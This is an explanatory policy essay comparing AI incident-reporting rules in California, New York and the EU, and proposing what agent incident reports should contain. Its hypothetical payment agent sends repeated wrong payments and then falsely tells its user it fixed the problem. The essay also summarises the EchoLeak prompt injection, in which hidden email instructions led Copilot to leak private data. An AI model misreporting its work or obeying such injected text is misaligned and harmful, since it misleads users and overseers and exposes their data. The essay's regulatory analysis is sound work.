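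New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Its final version adopts California's definition (Sidhu, Scholefield et al., *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, 2026), but the reporting deadline is 72 hours instead of California's 15 days. The deadline also applies when a company reasonably believes an incident has occurred (Route Fifty, *Hochul signs watered down AI regs*, 2025), while in California a company can wait until it is sure. A new office in New York's Department of Financial Services can write further rules, according to an alert from the law firm Wiley (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026).

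The European Union's AI Act defines a "serious incident" to include a death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and violations of fundamental rights. *Article 73* requires companies that provide "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring or credit scoring, to report these incidents. A separate article covers the most capable general-purpose models and sets no deadline beyond "without undue delay." Companies that sign the EU's Code of Practice, however, commit to reporting infrastructure disruptions within two days, serious cybersecurity breaches within five, deaths within ten, and other serious harm within fifteen.

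| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | EU, general-purpose models | EU, high-risk systems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | August 2025; enforceable since August 2026 | August 2026 on the Act's original timetable |
| Who reports | Frontier developers | Frontier developers | Providers of models with "systemic risk" | Providers of the systems |
| What counts | Critical safety incident | Critical safety incident | Serious incident | Serious incident |
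| Deadline | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | Without undue delay; 2 to 15 days under the Code | 2, 10 or 15 days |
| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services; in imminent danger, a suitable authority such as the police | New state office | EU AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | National market surveillance authority |
| What the public sees | Yearly anonymized summary | Yearly report from the office | No routine publication of reports | No routine publication of reports |
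| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher | Set by each country |

The start date for high-risk systems in the table may change, because the European Commission proposed in November 2025 to postpone most of the duties for them. California's $1 million penalty applies only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, for whom it is less than a day's revenue. Smaller frontier developers also have to report, but SB 53 sets no fine if they don't.

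Congress has not passed a comparable federal law. One Senate bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, would make developers submit advanced models to a federal testing program, which differs from reporting incidents after release. SB 53 lets California accept compliance with a future federal reporting rule instead of its own, provided the federal rule is at least as strict.

Nobody outside government knows how many reports companies have filed. California's Office of Emergency Services must produce yearly summaries starting January 1, 2027, the same day New York's law takes effect.

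### A wrong payment under these rules

Suppose a small manufacturer uses an agent to pay its bills. The agent confuses two suppliers with similar names and sends $18,000 to the wrong one. It notices the mismatch and asks the bank to reverse the payment. The bank's page shows the reversal as "pending," which the agent treats as a failure, so it clicks "send again" four times. Each click repeats the original payment, which brings the total loss to $90,000, 80% of it from the attempt to fix the first error. The agent then tells its user that it has corrected the payment.

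Neither California nor New York would require a report. The loss is less than $100,000, far below the $1 billion threshold, and nobody was hurt. The agent's false message doesn't meet the deception test either, because it misled a customer rather than getting around the developer's controls.

The EU's rules for general-purpose models require the $90,000 loss to be reported if it counts as "serious harm" to property. The Act sets no minimum amount. A loss that bankrupts a small firm might qualify, but a company could reasonably decide that it doesn't. The rules for high-risk systems probably don't apply, because paying invoices isn't one of the listed uses.

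Changing the facts shows where the thresholds lie:

| What happens | California and New York | EU, general-purpose models |
|---|---|---|
| One firm loses $90,000 | No report | Doubtful |
| The same fault costs 12,000 firms $90,000 each, or $1.08 billion | Unclear | Report likely |
| The agent keeps paying after its user orders it to stop, and one firm loses $90,000 | No report | Doubtful |
| A clinic's suppliers go unpaid, and a patient dies for lack of medicine | Report if this counts as "loss of control" | Report, within ten days under the Code |

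The billion-dollar case is unclear for two reasons. Theft normally requires intent, so a mistaken payment may not count as theft, however large the total. The 12,000 losses would also have to count as a "single incident." Sidhu and colleagues list this as an open problem: whether harm spread across many people or deployments is one incident or many.

The duties also fall on whoever trained the model. A startup that built the payment agent on another company's model would have no duty to report under SB 53, even though it designed the agent's access to the bank and would hear the complaint first.

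OpenAI has since asked California to extend SB 53 to models still in training or evaluation. Constantin reports that OpenAI's proposal covers conduct that could get past another company's security and compromise confidential information. This would cover the Hugging Face hack but not the payments, because the agent had permission to use the account.

California may go further. In September, Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies to develop new safety rules (LAist, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*, 2026). The resulting recommendations include broader incident reporting, mandatory independent testing and a state power to order an emergency shutdown (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). They are not yet law, and it is unclear from the announcement whether the broader reporting would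 cover ordinary financial losses.

### What an agent incident report should contain

California's reporting form must include the date, the reason the event qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the event involved the developer's internal use of a model. A company could complete the form without naming the model version or the tools the agent used, or describing anything the agent did after its first mistake.

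*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) proposes a much fuller report, borrowing from aviation, where investigators trace an accident through a chain of causes. It groups the causes of agent incidents into the system (such as its training and standing instructions), the context (such as the task and the tools), and errors in how the agent observes, understands, decides or acts. The payment example has a possible cause in each group. The company may have set no limit on repeated payments, the bank's "send again" button may have been badly labeled, and the agent misunderstood the word "pending." Each would need a different fix, and the bank would have to fix the button.

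To tell such causes apart, Ezell and colleagues separate what a company should report from what it should keep in case an investigator asks:

| Information | In the report | Kept for investigators | What it could show about the payments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activity logs | Redacted extracts | The user's request, standing instructions, written reasoning and every action | Why the agent treated "pending" as a failure |
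| System | Exact model and system version, settings, links to public documents | Change logs, training methods | Whether a recent update introduced the fault |
| Tools | Name, version and what each tool lets the agent do | Each tool's state before, during and after use | What the bank's page displayed before each click |

The written reasoning is especially useful because it can help identify causes in all three groups. But Ezell and colleagues caution that it doesn't always match the process that produced an action, so investigators have to check it against the rest of the log.

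Ezell and colleagues use EchoLeak, a flaw found in Microsoft 365 Copilot in 2025, as their case study. An attacker could send an email with hidden instructions that made the assistant reveal private data without the user doing anything. Researchers reported the flaw and Microsoft fixed it. From public information, Ezell and colleagues couldn't tell whether Copilot had misclassified the hidden text as a genuine request or had identified it as malicious and followed it anyway. Without the logs and a record of the changes, outsiders also couldn't judge how much risk remained after the fix.

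An agent's logs may be deleted before anyone asks for them. Ezell and colleagues note that in 2025 Anthropic stored inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, with exceptions, and that both Anthropic and OpenAI let some approved customers have no data stored. A manufacturer that checks its accounts once a month might discover the missing $90,000 only after the records had been deleted. Ezell and colleagues therefore suggest keeping records longer for agents that can buy things or help with financial decisions. SB 53 does not require companies to keep an agent's logs.

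Sidhu and colleagues compared reporting templates from the European Commission, the OECD and Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, and found little agreement on what a report is for. Even the "end date" the Commission asks for is ambiguous. In the payment example, it could be the date the agent stopped paying, the company fixed the fault or the manufacturer got its money back.

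### Explaining the event

The robotaxi cases suggest five rules for such reports. The most basic is that a company should explain what happened as well as hand over the evidence. Cruise played regulators a video and left them to notice that the car had dragged a pedestrian. An agent's log would be harder to follow than a 45-second video because it might run to thousands of lines and record the four extra payments in the same format as routine ones.

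SB 53 has the opposite weakness, since it requires a brief explanation but no evidence. A company's explanation could be wrong or self-serving, and no one could tell without the log. The report should therefore include both the explanation and the log, with each claim tied to the part of the log that supports it.

The main objection is legal liability. A clear account of a mistake is useful to anyone who wants to sue, so lawyers will want to keep it vague. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* notes that the Commission does not treat a report as an admission of wrongdoing. That helps, but a court can still consider the facts. LAist's *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* (2026) describes a lawsuit by the state's attorney general over the hack that OpenAI had disclosed voluntarily. The suit is based on weak safeguards, not the disclosure, but another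 company might still conclude that it is safer to keep quiet. This is a good argument for making reports compulsory.

Early explanations are more likely to contain mistakes, which companies complained about with the old one-day crash reports. A company can deal with this by marking each fact as known, estimated or unknown. A first-day report can usefully include a statement such as "We do not yet know whether the agent made further payments."

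### Including what the agent did after the first error

Cruise's first federal report left out the dragging, and a report on the payment agent could similarly describe only the first $18,000 mistake. Unlike the federal crash order, SB 53 doesn't require a description of what happened afterward. Adding a single question about what the agent did between its first error and when someone stopped it would fix this.

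The answer could expose private information. While trying to recover the money, the agent might have read the manufacturer's email, opened its bank statements and written to the wrong supplier, who never agreed to deal with an AI system. Sidhu and colleagues add that removing names may not be enough, because attackers can sometimes work out who the data describes. The report should therefore contain a timeline of actions and amounts, with the full log available only to investigators. The regulator can usually learn from the timeline that the agent paid five times, without reading the emails.

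An incident involving a long-running agent also has no obvious end. The agent might send a wrong payment on Monday and use the incorrect balance to plan Thursday's purchases. The report could cover everything until a person has taken back control of the affected accounts, with any later effects added in updates.

### Making someone responsible for updates

Under SB 53, a developer that learns more after its first report "may" file an amended one. A company that reported the first payment and discovered the other four a day later would have no duty to update its report. The law forbids materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but this incident falls well below that level. The EU's Code is stricter and calls for updates at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident.

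The person named as responsible for reporting an agent incident has to know what happened, and Cruise's paralegal did not. That person needs access to the logs and the engineers, and should have to confirm on a fixed date that the report is still accurate.

With agents, it may be unclear which company that person should work for. The startup knows what the customer asked for, the model's developer can examine the model, and the bank knows where the money went. New York has recognized part of this problem. The governor's signing memo, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), allows a developer reporting on a model modified by an unaffiliated company to describe the limits of its knowledge. That is fair to the developer, but it can leave nobody with a full account of the incident. The company that runs the agent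 should be responsible for the report because it deals with the customer and controls what the agent can access. The other companies should have to answer its questions.

Incident reporting works badly when someone runs a downloaded model on their own computer. The developer may never learn of an incident, and the user may be the person who caused it.

### Reporting exposure with incidents

Calculating an agent's failure rate requires the number of tasks it attempted, just as calculating a crash rate requires the number of miles driven. For *The Agent Incident Registry*, Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026) gathered 487 public records of agent-related events from 2022 to 2026, without a count of the tasks agents attempted. In 336 of these records, an agent built on generative AI took the action, and 81 of those cases, or 24%, involved actual harm. Kumar and colleagues warn that the 24% describes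 their collection and not the risk of using an agent. Many of the cases without actual harm are researchers' demonstrations. Adding another 336 harmless demonstrations would lower the share to 12%, even if agents were no safer.

Companies could object that task counts reveal how their business is doing. Publishing ranges, or delaying publication by a few months, would mostly solve this. Deciding what to count is harder. A company could make its failure rate look lower by dividing each purchase into ten "tasks," so the regulator would have to define the unit. For payments, the number of transactions and the total amount are both reasonable measures, and bank records can confirm them.

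Exposure data also helps answer the objection that a lower threshold would bury regulators in trivial reports. If a purchasing agent failed 100 times a day and an official spent half an hour on each failure, that one product would need more than six full-time reviewers. But the company could send monthly totals for small failures, by type and amount, and individual reports only for large losses, cases where the agent made things worse, and faults that suddenly become common. The totals would still reveal small harms that add up, such as a $5 overcharge on every order.

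### Letting outsiders report

The Austin school district could count Waymo's illegal passes because its buses had their own cameras. People who deal with AI agents also notice failures that the company's monitoring misses. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of cloud services for generative AI in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. In the payment example, the agent reported to its user that everything was fine, so the manufacturer's bookkeeper or the wrong supplier would probably notice the problem first.

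California already lets the public report critical safety incidents through a confidential online portal, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. New York's office must also set up a way for the public to report them, according to IRMI, a publisher for the insurance industry. But both states must ask on their forms why the event qualifies as a critical safety incident, and a bookkeeper whose company lost $90,000 could not give a good reason. California's office must review developers' reports but only "may" review the public's.

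Outsiders may also send false, duplicate or incomplete reports, and a competitor could use AI to write thousands of them. When a report involves a payment, a transaction number would let officials quickly check that the payment exists. OpenAI already lets users attach a conversation number to a complaint, and Ezell and colleagues point out that the company can use it to find the matching log. A public reporting form could also ask for the conversation number.

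People who report dangers from inside a company also need protection. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reported that late amendments to SB 53 narrowed who qualifies for it. SB 53 itself protects employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. The remote workers who saw parts of the Cruise crash were contractors, so people in their position at an AI company would probably not qualify. An older California law still protects other employees who report a violation, but they could have less protection if they report a danger that doesn't break any law.

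### Voluntary databases and compulsory reports

Several public databases already collect AI incidents. The AI Incident Database accepts reports from anyone and includes near misses, while the OECD's monitor draws on news stories. Anyone can search them for patterns, and they can include unusual failures that legislators did not think to define. But they contain almost none of the logs, system details or tool information that would reveal a cause, as Ezell and colleagues explain. They also depend on someone noticing the event and being willing to talk about it.

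Mandatory reports could supply the missing information, but current laws require them for very few events and let outsiders see very little of what is reported. California exempts individual reports from its public records law. Hiding some details is reasonable, because a description of how an agent escaped its sandbox could help someone repeat the escape. But a yearly anonymized summary hides too much. Customers won't learn which agent failed, and other developers might wait a year for a warning about a fault their own agents share.

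Mandatory and voluntary reporting suit different kinds of incidents. Companies should have to report serious harm, because those with the most to hide are the least likely to volunteer it. Near misses are hard to define in law and easy to conceal, so a voluntary system may collect more reports of them. NASA runs such a system for American aviation and removes names from the reports. The Federal Aviation Administration generally waives penalties for unintentional violations that people report promptly. An AI version could offer the same protection to an engineer who reports that an agent nearly paid the wrong supplier.

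### What a regulator would need to use the reports

In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) describe SB 53 as a law that trusts companies to manage risks and gives government ways to check their claims. They say California still has to decide, among other things, how to triage incident information, and they want the state to build its capacity for evaluation.

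SB 53 provides weak checks on incident reports. It requires the emergency office to review developers' reports but gives it no specific power to demand logs, order a company to preserve them or test the model involved. After the Hugging Face hack, the attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI for information (CBS News, *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*, 2026). Subpoenas are powerful, but they are slow for routine questions and can arrive after logs have expired. The European Commission has more power to investigate, since it can request documents from providers of general-purpose models and, in some cases, get access to a model to evaluate it.

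A regulator that received one serious report a day about a widely used agent, and spent two working days on each, would need three or four people to read and check them. Ten full investigations a year, at 60 working days each, would take about three more. Some would have to be engineers who can rerun the same version of an agent on a copy of the bank's website, and others would need to know payments or cybersecurity. The team would be small by government standards but hard to hire, because AI companies want the same people and can pay them far more.

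The team would also need a way to act on its findings. For the payment agent, the most useful power would be narrow, such as ordering the company to require human approval for repeat payments until it shows the fault is gone. California's proposed emergency shutdown power is meant for much greater dangers, and a regulator would hesitate to switch off a service with millions of users over duplicate invoices.
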